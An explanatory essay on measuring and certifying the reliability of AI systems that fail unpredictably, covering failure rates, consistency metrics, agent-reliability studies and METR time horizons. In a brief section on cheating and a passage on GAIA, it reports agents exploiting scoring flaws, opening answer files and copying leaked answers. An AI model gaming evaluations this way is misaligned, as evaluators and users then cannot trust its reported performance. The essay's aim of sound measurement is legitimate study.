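# Describing and certifying the reliability of AI systems that sometimes fail

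## What it means for an AI system to succeed only some of the time

The reliability of a machine or a program is the probability that it does what its specification requires, under stated conditions, for a stated number of uses or length of time. Engineers first measured it for valves, relays and aircraft parts, and later, after much argument, for software. Machine learning has reopened that argument. Many AI systems do a task correctly most of the time, but nobody can predict when they will fail. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, observed that people tolerate a lot of error even in medical diagnosis, yet expect an AI product on their phone to work the same way every time, like ordinary software.

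Suppose an insurer wants an AI assistant to settle claims. Before launch, its staff test the assistant on 1,000 past claims whose correct settlement they know, and it gets 10 wrong. In use, it will handle 10,000 claims a day. If the error rate stays the same, it will get about 100 claims wrong every day, and no one will know in advance which ones.

### Why nobody can check a learned system line by line

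A reviewer of an ordinary program can compare each rule in the code with the rule in the specification. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) explain in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that developers turn to machine learning where rules cannot describe the behaviour they want. They choose a flexible mathematical function with adjustable parameters and collect example inputs paired with correct outputs. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs for those inputs are close to the correct ones. Developers usually then freeze the parameters and put the system into use. The function returns an output for any input, including inputs far from every example, for which the output may be badly wrong. No theory predicts how accurate the function will be, so developers measure its accuracy on examples they held back from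 training.

The specification is missing here. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, asks "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Nobody can write one out in full, which is why developers train a model instead. The training examples can't replace the specification either. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that they are necessarily incomplete and may not represent the inputs that will arrive, so a model that fits them is correct only with respect to them. Likewise, the insurer can write down what a policy covers, but not how to read every photograph of a dented door.

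Inspecting the model's internals does not help much either. Ladkin (2024) notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that engineers mostly treat trained software as a black box, and that the techniques in IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, do not handle software whose internal workings are hard to analyze. Statistical testing could in theory fill the gap, though he adds that its use for safety-related software is controversial. Even without a rule for producing the right answer, the insurer can often judge whether a given answer is right, and so can count how many are.

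### Failures and failure rates

A system fails when it does not do what its specification requires, and that specification can be quite narrow. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, give the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. A valve that takes 16 seconds has failed, but one that closes within the limit has not, even if it is slower than its designers intended. They also distinguish a failure, which is an event at a particular moment, from a fault, which is a lasting state. A defect in a program is a fault, and it can exist for years before some input causes a failure.

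Someone has to define failure for an AI system before its failures can be counted. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is meaningless without a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. They count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, but they count it as a success when a system notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a person. Suppose that, besides the 10 wrong settlements, the assistant paid the right amount in 5 cases while citing a clause that the policy does not contain, and passed 30 cases to staff. The insurer could report 10 failures, 15 if it included the false citations, or 45 if it also included the cases passed to staff because it had bought the assistant to avoid staff work. Here, a failure means a wrong settlement, so the count is 10.

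A failure rate is the share of uses in which a system fails under stated conditions, or the number of failures per hour or mile. The unit depends on whether the system acts on demand or continuously. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) contrasts the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, with aircraft flight control, which runs continuously and may be required to have a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. The claims assistant acts on demand, like the shutdown software, so the natural unit for its failure rate is the claim.

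Choosing the wrong unit can flatter a system badly. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr describe a model for visual inspection that is right on 95 percent of images. Some of the items it inspects need up to 30 images each, and the chance of at least one mistake per item is then $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 78.5 percent. (The sum assumes that mistakes on different images are independent. If poor lighting spoils all the images of one item together, mistakes cluster and fewer items suffer.)

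### Where the probability lies

A probability of failure can come from randomness in the model, from the mix of cases it receives, or from what its assessors do not know about its faults. People often confuse these three sources, which have different remedies.

One source of variation is random choice. A claims assistant probably runs on a language model, which writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. The same claim can therefore lead to one settlement on Monday and another on Tuesday. Developers can set the "temperature", the parameter that governs this draw, to zero so that the software always takes the most likely token, but in practice the answers often still vary.

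*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the nondeterminism to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order of additions inside a language model depends on how many users' requests the server processes together, which depends on how busy it is. The server would produce the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a single user cannot see the other requests, so the variation looks random to them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports high unreliability at temperature zero, because tiny differences compound over tokens and over turns of the conversation.

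Now imagine that the insurer removes all of this and runs a perfectly repeatable assistant. It still has a failure probability. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, sets out why, for models in aircraft. After training, the model is a fixed function $f$. A given input always produces the same output, and that output is always right or always wrong. But inputs arrive with different frequencies, so the probability of failure is

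$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x),$$

where $x$ runs over the possible inputs, $\Pr(x)$ is how often $x$ arrives, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the model's output for $x$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. In words: add up the frequencies of all the inputs on which the model fails.

Say the assistant always misreads repair invoices in a foreign currency, which come with 0.6 percent of claims, always mishandles claims where two policies overlap, another 0.4 percent, and settles everything else correctly. There is no chance anywhere in it, and it fails on 1 percent of claims. If the holiday season doubles the share of foreign invoices, the rate rises to 1.6 percent, or 160 failures a day, with no change to the assistant. (Hence a failure rate needs an operational profile beside it: the range of situations the system will meet, with how often each occurs.)

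A dice-rolling assistant, unlike this repeatable one, can get any claim wrong, each time with probability 1 percent. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance of a model's score on a question into the variance due to which question comes up and the variance due to repeated answers to the same question. Both assistants have a total variance of $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$, but it comes entirely from which question comes up for the repeatable assistant and entirely from the repeated answers for the dice-rolling one.

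The insurer needs to run the same 1,000 claims twice to tell the two assistants apart, because each will fail on roughly 10 claims in a single pass. On the second pass, the repeatable assistant will fail on the same claims again, while the one that fails at random will fail on almost entirely different ones. If the insurer processes each claim three times and uses the majority result, the assistant that fails at random will go from 100 failures a day to about 3, but the repeatable assistant will stay at 100.

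Real language models fall somewhere between failing at random and always failing on the same questions. Wang found, over many pairs of models, that variation between repeated answers was typically larger than variation between questions. These figures concern the difference between two models' scores on the same questions, where much of the shared difficulty cancels out. They therefore don't show how much of one model's failure rate is repeatable, or that majority voting would reduce it.

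The remaining source of uncertainty is ignorance of the true failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes uncertainty in the world, such as which claim will come next, from uncertainty in people's beliefs about the world, such as whether the failure rate really is below some figure. The insurer has seen 10 failures in 1,000 claims. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1.5 percent would do that well or better in about 12 percent of such tests, and the insurer would then plan for 100 failures a day and get 150. Further testing reduces this kind of uncertainty but doesn't change the failure rate.

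The repeatable assistant's failure probability also partly reflects ignorance. Somebody who knew all its faults and tomorrow's post could list tomorrow's failures in advance. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) makes this point about ordinary programs. Engineers know neither the future inputs nor the faults, and if they knew which inputs would fail, they would use that knowledge to fix the program. Everyone who has to decide whether to use the system lacks this knowledge, so for them the probability fairly describes what to expect.

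### Random failures and systematic faults

Safety engineers use an older distinction between random hardware failures and systematic failures. Under IEC 61508, as quoted by Lundteigen and Rausand, a random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from physical degradation, such as corrosion of a contact or wear in a bearing. A systematic failure is tied deterministically to a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation. A typical example is a wrong formula in the code, which is present from the start and causes a failure when certain inputs trigger it.

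Engineers measure the rates of random failures and set numerical limits for them, but they prescribe careful development to guard against systematic faults. Pai explains that in civil aviation, probability targets apply only to hardware, while software must be developed to a required level of rigour that rises as the consequences of failure get worse.

Some software experts concluded that reliability figures for programs were meaningless because programs fail systematically. Bishop and colleagues recall discussing this some thirty years before writing their paper. Littlewood and Strigini reply that "systematic" describes how a fault causes a failure once a triggering input arrives, but the arrival of such inputs is uncertain, for a payroll program as much as for a neural network. This seems right, and the sum over inputs above is the same argument in symbols.

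*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help uncover the design problems behind systematic failures, and that these difficulties grow with machine-learned models. The complaint about design problems is fair, since the insurer can't tell from a 1 percent failure rate that foreign invoices are causing the trouble. But the insurer needs to know the rate as well as the cause when deciding whether to launch, and how feasible it is to measure a failure rate depends on how low the rate is. Testing quickly reveals a failure in every hundred claims, whereas nobody will observe a flight controller for the billion hours that a rate of $10^{-9}$ suggests.

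Sources disagree on whether the failures of learned systems are random or systematic. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats the systems' behaviour as probabilistic and counts their failures against the budget for random failures. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) similarly holds that all machine-learned models are stochastic and therefore subject to random errors. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) treats the failures as systematic but still sets a numerical target, arguing that some faults will very probably remain and that engineers can estimate the chance of triggering them. This last position looks the soundest, because it fits a frozen image classifier, which neither wears out nor behaves randomly, and also allows a numerical target. Pai takes a similar approach,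 deriving a limit of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ failures per flight for the learned component of a device that warns pilots of no-entry signs on the ground.

Even so, the old category fits awkwardly because it rests on three assumptions. The first is that someone can find the cause of a failure and design it out. A trained model has no faulty line to correct, so developers retrain it, which can change its outputs on claims it used to settle correctly. The second is that the same circumstances always bring the same failure. This is true of the dice-rolling assistant only if the circumstances include the random draw and the load on the server. The third is that people agree on what a fault is. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) remarks that many experts would call misclassification and nondeterminism features of machine learning as readily as bugs, and warns that developers can escape accountability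 by blaming errors on unavoidable bugs.

### The questions for anyone who relies on such a system

The insurer now has to decide how to describe its assistant. It could start with "wrong on 1 percent of claims", but that figure is the same for the repeatable assistant and the dice-rolling one, and a useful description would distinguish them. Researchers have proposed several measures of agent reliability for this purpose. The insurer may also wonder whether the assistant is *competent* to settle claims. A human adjuster with the same record might well be considered good, and philosophers have disputed since antiquity whether an expert can miss the goal without any lapse in expertise. The insurer also needs to know whether 1,000 old claims can support a statement about millions of new ones.

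Finally, somebody must decide what failure is acceptable. A hundred wrong settlements a day may be tolerable if policyholders can appeal and staff correct the mistakes quickly, but not if the money never arrives. Safety-critical industries make much of that decision through safety cases and certification. In a safety case, engineers set out step by step why they believe a system is safe enough for a particular use, and give their evidence for each step. Certification is a formal statement by an authorized body that a system meets stated requirements. Pan and colleagues propose something similar to a safety case for AI, a written "reliability case" whose evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change.

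## Measuring reliability: success rates, consistency and predictable failure

Two systems with the same average success rate can suit quite different users. To make the differences easier to see, suppose that the repeatable and the dice-rolling claims assistants now each settle only 90 percent of claims correctly.

### What repeated attempts reveal

Researchers tell such systems apart by running each task several times. They do this mostly with AI agents, systems in which a language model works through a task by taking actions such as searching a database or issuing a refund. Two of their measures have confusingly similar names. For a single task, pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, credit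 the standard estimate of pass@k to Chen and colleagues and pass^k itself to Yao and colleagues. If a system succeeds on task $i$ with probability $p_i$, then over $M$ equally common tasks

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^k .$$

The repeatable assistant has $p = 1$ on nine tenths of claims and $p = 0$ on the rest, so repeating an attempt never changes the result. The dice-rolling assistant has $p = 0.9$ on every claim. It almost never fails eight times in a row ($0.1^8$ is one in a hundred million), but it succeeds on all eight attempts less than half the time.

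Outcome consistency, the mean of $(2p_i-1)^2$ over all tasks, measures how consistently repeated attempts at the same task end the same way. It is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for a task that succeeds half the time. Two runs of the dice-rolling assistant on the same claim agree with probability $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$. The formula rescales this probability so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1, which gives $2 \times 0.82 - 1 = 0.64$.

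| Measure | Repeatable assistant | Dice-rolling assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| pass@8 | 0.9 | almost 1 |
| pass^8 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

A programmer who can test code automatically should prefer a system that fails at random to one that always fails on the same requests. If the first version fails the tests, she can ask again, and within eight tries she will almost certainly have working code. For a tenth of her requests, the consistent system would never produce working code, however many times she asked.

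The insurer has no such test, since it pays out on the assistant's first answer. It would do better with the repeatable assistant if its staff could find out which tenth of claims go wrong. They could then settle those claims themselves and leave the rest to the assistant, which would get all of them right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that developers can debug a fixed set of failures and put guardrails around it, but not a set that changes on every run. It adds that an airline whose agent approves a refund request on three attempts out of five and refuses it on the other two may face legal claims, because customers in the same position get different answers. But if the insurer's staff cannot identify the failing claims, the repeatable assistant will get the same policyholders' claims wrong every time, however often they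 resubmit.

Pass^8, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task eight times in a row, should be computed for each task before averaging across tasks. Milletarì and Kundu imagine an agent that succeeds 20 percent of the time on one task, which makes up three quarters of the work, and 80 percent of the time on another, which makes up the rest. Its average success rate is 35 percent. Computing pass^8 from that average gives $0.35^8$, or about 0.02 percent. The correct figure is $0.75 \times 0.2^8 + 0.25 \times 0.8^8$, or about 4.2 percent, which is nearly 200 times higher because almost all the runs of eight successes come from the easier task.

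Estimates of pass^k are also noisy when runs are few. Suppose testers run one claim ten times and the assistant succeeds nine times. The standard unbiased estimate of pass^8 is the share of all possible groups of eight runs that contain no failure, which is 9 out of 45, or 0.2. If the failed run had succeeded, the estimate would have been 1. Because one run can change the estimate for a single task this much, testers should rely only on the average over many tasks.

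### Twelve measures for an agent

Rabanser and colleagues set out to describe how agents fail as well as how often. They surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control, and found four concerns that recur under different names. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it copes when conditions change. Predictability is whether anyone can tell in advance when it will fail. Safety, which they define narrowly, is how much harm its failures do. They turned these into twelve measures, each running from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

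The ranges in this table come from the authors' dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, and cover 15 agents, each built on a different model or model setting.

| Dimension | Measure | What testers compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean of $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Types of action | Similarity of the mix of actions between runs | 0.77–0.90 |
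| | Order of actions | Similarity of the sequence of actions between runs | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Steadiness of cost, time and similar quantities between runs | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with faulty tools, divided by normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats, divided by normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
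| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a random success got higher confidence than a random failure | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of tasks with violations | 0.39–0.88 |

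Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and discrimination is how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A claims assistant that is right on 90 percent of claims and always reports 90 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff decide which claims to check. Another assistant might report 60 percent on every claim it gets right and 50 percent on every claim it gets wrong. It is badly calibrated but discriminates perfectly, so staff could catch every failure by checking the claims marked 50 percent. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination.

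The robustness ratios are capped at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better under bad conditions than under good ones. They also don't measure how accurate the agent is to begin with. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds on only 16.7 percent of tasks but scores 1.00, the maximum, for robustness to faults.

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score alone. A score of 0.87 is not a probability, so it is not reliability in the engineering sense. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and call their measures a working operationalization, because nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a failure, what range of tasks to expect or what operating conditions to assume for agents that can encounter almost any web page or instruction.

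They deliberately leave safety out of the average. An agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1 percent would still get a high score, and good scores elsewhere would hide the problem further. They want users to treat safety as a separate hard limit. This is sensible, but their safety score has a milder form of the same weakness. To calculate it, they multiply the share of tasks with violations by the average severity of those violations and subtract the result from 1. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent that commits a severe violation, such as destroying customer data, on 1 percent of tasks therefore gets the same 0.99 as one that commits a minor violation on 4 percent. Anyone setting a hard limit would need to look at the severe violations directly.

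### What the agents did

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid 2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with known answers). GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

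Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the developers allowed it. The team then repeated the tasks with instructions reworded by another model, with a 20 percent chance of a fault each time the agent called a tool, and with altered date formats and field names. After a task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The team used a language model, GPT-4o, to judge from the records whether the agent had broken any rules.

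Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Across all 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 16.7 to 80.0 percent and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

Agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another run. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but carry them out in a different order, which makes them harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from run to run.

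A preprint of the study gave outcome consistency scores of 30 to 75 percent, but four readers found a mistake in the formula. It estimated the spread of results with a correction meant for small samples, which gave every task without a unanimous result a negative score, and the program then raised those scores to zero. An agent that succeeded on four runs out of five therefore got the same score as one that succeeded on three. The final version uses $(2p-1)^2$, which gives 0.36 for four out of five and 0.04 for three. The new formula describes the observed runs and slightly overstates an erratic agent's underlying consistency. The dice-rolling assistant would average 0.71 over five runs, against a true value of 0.64.

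Judging roughly from the corrected scores, the most accurate agent resembles the repeatable claims assistant more than the dice-rolling one, though neither closely. It succeeded on 80 percent of tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.85, compared with the 0.36 expected if its failures were pure chance. If we split the variance of its results as we did earlier for repeated answers, a little under a quarter comes from differences between runs of the same task, or somewhat more after allowing for the small number of runs. The rest comes from differences between tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports nearly the same split for Anthropic's Sonnet model on a different set of 87 tasks, with a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them.

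*A Trust Layer* also shows that an average can almost completely hide random variation between runs. On 50 repeated tasks, the share with varying results ranged from 18.0 percent for GPT-Sol to 46.0 percent for Sonnet. Some recorded successes became failures on a second run, and some recorded failures became successes. These changes largely offset each other, so no model's average score rose by more than 0.03. The variation was concentrated in a minority of tasks, and the median task hardly varied.

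In tests of robustness, Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents handled tool failures and reformatted data well, but did worse when instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. The rewordings imitated ordinary users' typos, abbreviations and half-finished sentences. Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench, perhaps because an agent that misreads a GAIA question may start a different web search and not recover, whereas customer service tasks allow only a few sensible sequences of actions. The researchers caution that their faults and format changes cover a small part of real use, so the high scores on those two measures may not last.

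Calibration improved noticeably with newer models, especially Anthropic's, although every agent remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, from a very low level, and stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, most agents' most confident answers were no more likely to be correct than answers chosen at random, with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 as modest exceptions. This is the study's most discouraging result for an insurer that wants to send doubtful claims to staff, because an assistant can estimate its overall success rate accurately and still fail to identify which claims it will get wrong.

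Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind.

### How far to trust the scores

Some of the measures that Rabanser and colleagues describe as independent of raw accuracy still partly depend on it. If an agent's average success rate is $a$, its outcome consistency cannot fall below $(2a-1)^2$. This minimum is 0 at 50 percent accuracy, 0.64 at 90 percent and 1 at 100 percent, so high accuracy guarantees high consistency. Very low accuracy does too, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The agent with 16.7 percent accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than most of the other agents.

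The Brier score also depends on accuracy. An agent with no idea which tasks it had failed could report its average success rate $a$ every time and score $1 - a(1-a)$, which is 0.75 at 50 percent accuracy and 0.84 at 80 percent. The three most accurate agents on the dashboard, at 79 to 80 percent, have Brier scores of 0.80 or 0.81, so each would have scored higher by doing this. This seems to support the authors' pessimism about self-knowledge, but the score's dependence on accuracy also means that part of any rise in "predictability" is just a rise in accuracy.

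The six agents with the highest overall reliability are also the six most accurate. The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends on how the gains are measured. Between the lowest-ranked agent and the highest-ranked one, accuracy rises from 16.7 to 74.6 percent and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. As shares of the lowest-ranked agent's distance from a perfect score, the gains are much closer, at 70 percent for accuracy and 58 percent for reliability. Robustness, which makes up a third of the overall reliability score, had little room to rise because every agent scored at least 0.84 on it.

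Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan anticipate some of this in *New Paper*, a post about the preprint. They grant that progress in reliability isn't necessarily slow just because it is slower than progress in accuracy. Extending a straight line through their data would give perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't expect progress to be linear, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. They also grant that a perfectly accurate agent would be reliable on every measure, but they answer that current agents are far from perfect and that two agents with the same accuracy can still fail in very different ways. That answer holds up, as the two claims assistants show, but it supports reporting the separate measures more than it supports the overall score.

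In an open review on PREreview, the reviewer questions giving the measures equal weight. A bank cares far more about rule violations than about steady computing costs, a research assistant's users may not, and equal weights suit neither. The reviewer also asks whether the measures overlap so much that the average counts the same quality twice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids both problems by using much the same measures without combining them. Its testers set a minimum for the results before the runs begin. This seems the better way to decide whether to use a particular agent, because in an average, a strength the user doesn't need can offset an unacceptable weakness.

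The harm scores depend on a language model's judgment, and the reviewer points out that nobody has established how reliable that judge is. While revising the study, the team also found that agents working on GAIA could open a file containing the correct answers, could recognize the benchmark from folder names, and sometimes went straight to websites that had copied the answers. The team fixed all three problems before producing the final results. An agent that looks up answers appears both accurate and consistent, so such leaks inflate several measures at once.

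Faulty answer keys can also make agents look less reliable than they are. Accuracy and calibration were both much better on the 26 sound τ-bench tasks than on the full 50. If an agent solves a task and reports high confidence, but the answer key is wrong, the agent is scored as overconfident.

### Confidence on an easier benchmark

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, reports different findings on confidence. It tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on 39 tasks in which an agent must rerun the code behind a scientific paper and reproduce its results. Each agent repeated the tasks five times after the main test. The average success rate was 93 percent, and the average confidence was 32.1 percent.

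With a gap that large, the calibration score of the pooled runs can be at most 0.39, near the bottom of the range in the earlier study. But these agents were far too underconfident, whereas the τ-bench agents were overconfident. Nadgir and colleagues found that an agent's confidence tracked the number of error messages it had met, which was unrelated to whether it succeeded. Even a successful installation of old scientific software usually produces many error messages. No agent did better than random guessing at distinguishing its successes from its failures.

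The direction of this error depends on the task, and perhaps on how the question about confidence is worded, so an insurer can't simply assume that agents are overconfident and subtract a fixed amount from their stated confidence. The same study's results on consistency give more support to the view that reliability improves with capability. The most accurate of the five agents was also the most consistent, both in its results and in how much text it processed, although five agents from one company are a small sample.

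### Long tasks

Most real tasks take many steps, and a small failure rate compounds across them, as it did across the 30 images of an inspected item. If each step succeeds with probability $q$, the steps fail independently and any failed step makes the whole task fail, then a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $q^n$. With a 99 percent success rate per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. To complete nine in ten of these tasks, an agent needs a success rate of about 99.9 percent per step.

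Both assumptions can fail. Agents notice and repair some of their mistakes. If an agent corrects nine mistakes in ten, its effective success rate per step rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, and it finishes 90 percent of the 100-step tasks instead of 37 percent. Failures also come in clusters. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and they warn that multiplying the reliabilities of the parts is then invalid. Clustering can leave other tasks with fewer failures, as with the badly lit images, but a second agent that checks the first one's work adds little if it tends to miss the same mistakes.

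The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a version of the multiplication rule that uses time in place of steps. He measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need for it. His hypothesis is that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that for every further minute of human work the task contains, the agent has the same chance of failing, given that it has not failed already. Success rates then decay like a radioactive substance. If $h$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

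$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The system succeeds a quarter of the time on a task twice as long as $h$. The same rule gives the longest task that meets a required success rate. For 80 percent, that length is $h \times \log_2(1/0.8)$, or $0.32h$. For 99 percent, it is about a seventieth of $h$.

The hypothesis is easy to test with data from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI agents. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the agent succeeds 50 percent of the time. It calls this the agent's 50 percent time horizon. It also estimates an 80 percent horizon. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Under the half-life rule, its 80 percent horizon should be 0.32 of that, or 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes, less than a tenth of the 50 percent horizon.

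So a single constant hazard does not fit this model on this set of tasks. The hazard may still be constant within each task if some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 18 hours on 60 percent of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40 percent. At a length of 27 minutes, it would succeed on nearly all the easy tasks and just over half of the hard ones, for 80 percent overall. At 4 hours 49 minutes, it would fail on practically all the hard tasks but succeed on 83 percent of the easy ones, for 50 percent overall. This invented mixture reproduces both of METR's figures with a constant hazard in every task.

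Another possible explanation is that the hazard really does fall as a task goes on, for example because agents mostly fail by misunderstanding the assignment at the start. Repeated runs could help distinguish the two explanations. If the mixture explanation is right, an agent attempting tasks of about five hours would fail on the same ones nearly every time, as the repeatable claims assistant does. If all the tasks were equally hard and the hazard fell over time, the agent would fail on different tasks in each run.

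The difference for the user is largest when the required success rate is high. With a single half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, an agent would succeed 99 percent of the time on tasks of up to 4 minutes. With the mixture, the limit is about 1 minute, because failures on the hard tasks reach the permitted 1 percent almost immediately. If the user could recognize the hard tasks and keep them away from the agent, the limit would rise to more than 15 minutes, which a single horizon for all tasks does not show.

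### When an agent cheats

All of these figures depend on what counts as a failure. Agents sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Suppose that in 100 runs an agent succeeds honestly 40 times, passes by cheating 40 times and fails 20 times. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 80 percent if it counts as success, and 67 percent (40 of 60) if the runs with cheating are excluded.

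Time horizons can magnify such differences. If a model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in that rate greatly changes its 50 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR reported a 50 percent horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

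## The conditions to which a reliability claim refers

A success rate depends on which cases are counted, as well as on what counts as a failure. Suppose the insurer's assistant now settles 99 percent of all claims correctly. It gets 99.8 percent of routine claims right, but only 80 percent of claims from people writing in their second language. If this group sends 4 percent of the 10,000 daily claims, the assistant wrongly settles about 80 of their claims a day and about 19 from all other claimants combined.

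The insurer's assistant is 99 percent reliable across all claims but only 80 percent reliable on claims written in a second language. The statement "the assistant is 99 percent reliable" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies which claims it covers. The insurer's finance department can use the 99 percent figure to budget for corrections. A claimant who wrote in her second language has to decide whether 99 percent, 80 percent or perhaps some other figure applies to her claim.

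### The generality problem

This difficulty also arises in process reliabilism, a theory of justified belief. *What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) proposes that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who gets a good look at an animal from 30 yards is better justified in believing that it is a mountain goat than someone who glimpses it from far away, because people make fewer mistakes at close range. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. When a claimant believes that her settlement is correct because the assistant produced it, her belief is justified on this theory if believing the assistant is a reliable process.

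Goldman already noticed that people can describe a process broadly or narrowly, and that its reliability varies with the description. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, turned this into an objection to the whole theory. In their example, Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that a maple is there. Their argument applies to the claimant as well:

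1. Only a repeatable type of process has a success rate. Smith's look out of the window happened once, and so did the assistant's handling of this claim.
2. Every such event belongs to an unlimited number of types. Smith used her eyes, classified a tree by its leaves, and did so indoors in the daytime. The assistant settled a claim, settled a claim in a second language, and settled a claim on a Tuesday.
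3. These types differ in their success rates.
4. Nothing about the event marks one type as the one whose success rate matters.

It follows that "a reliable process produced this belief" is incomplete until someone adds a rule for choosing the type.

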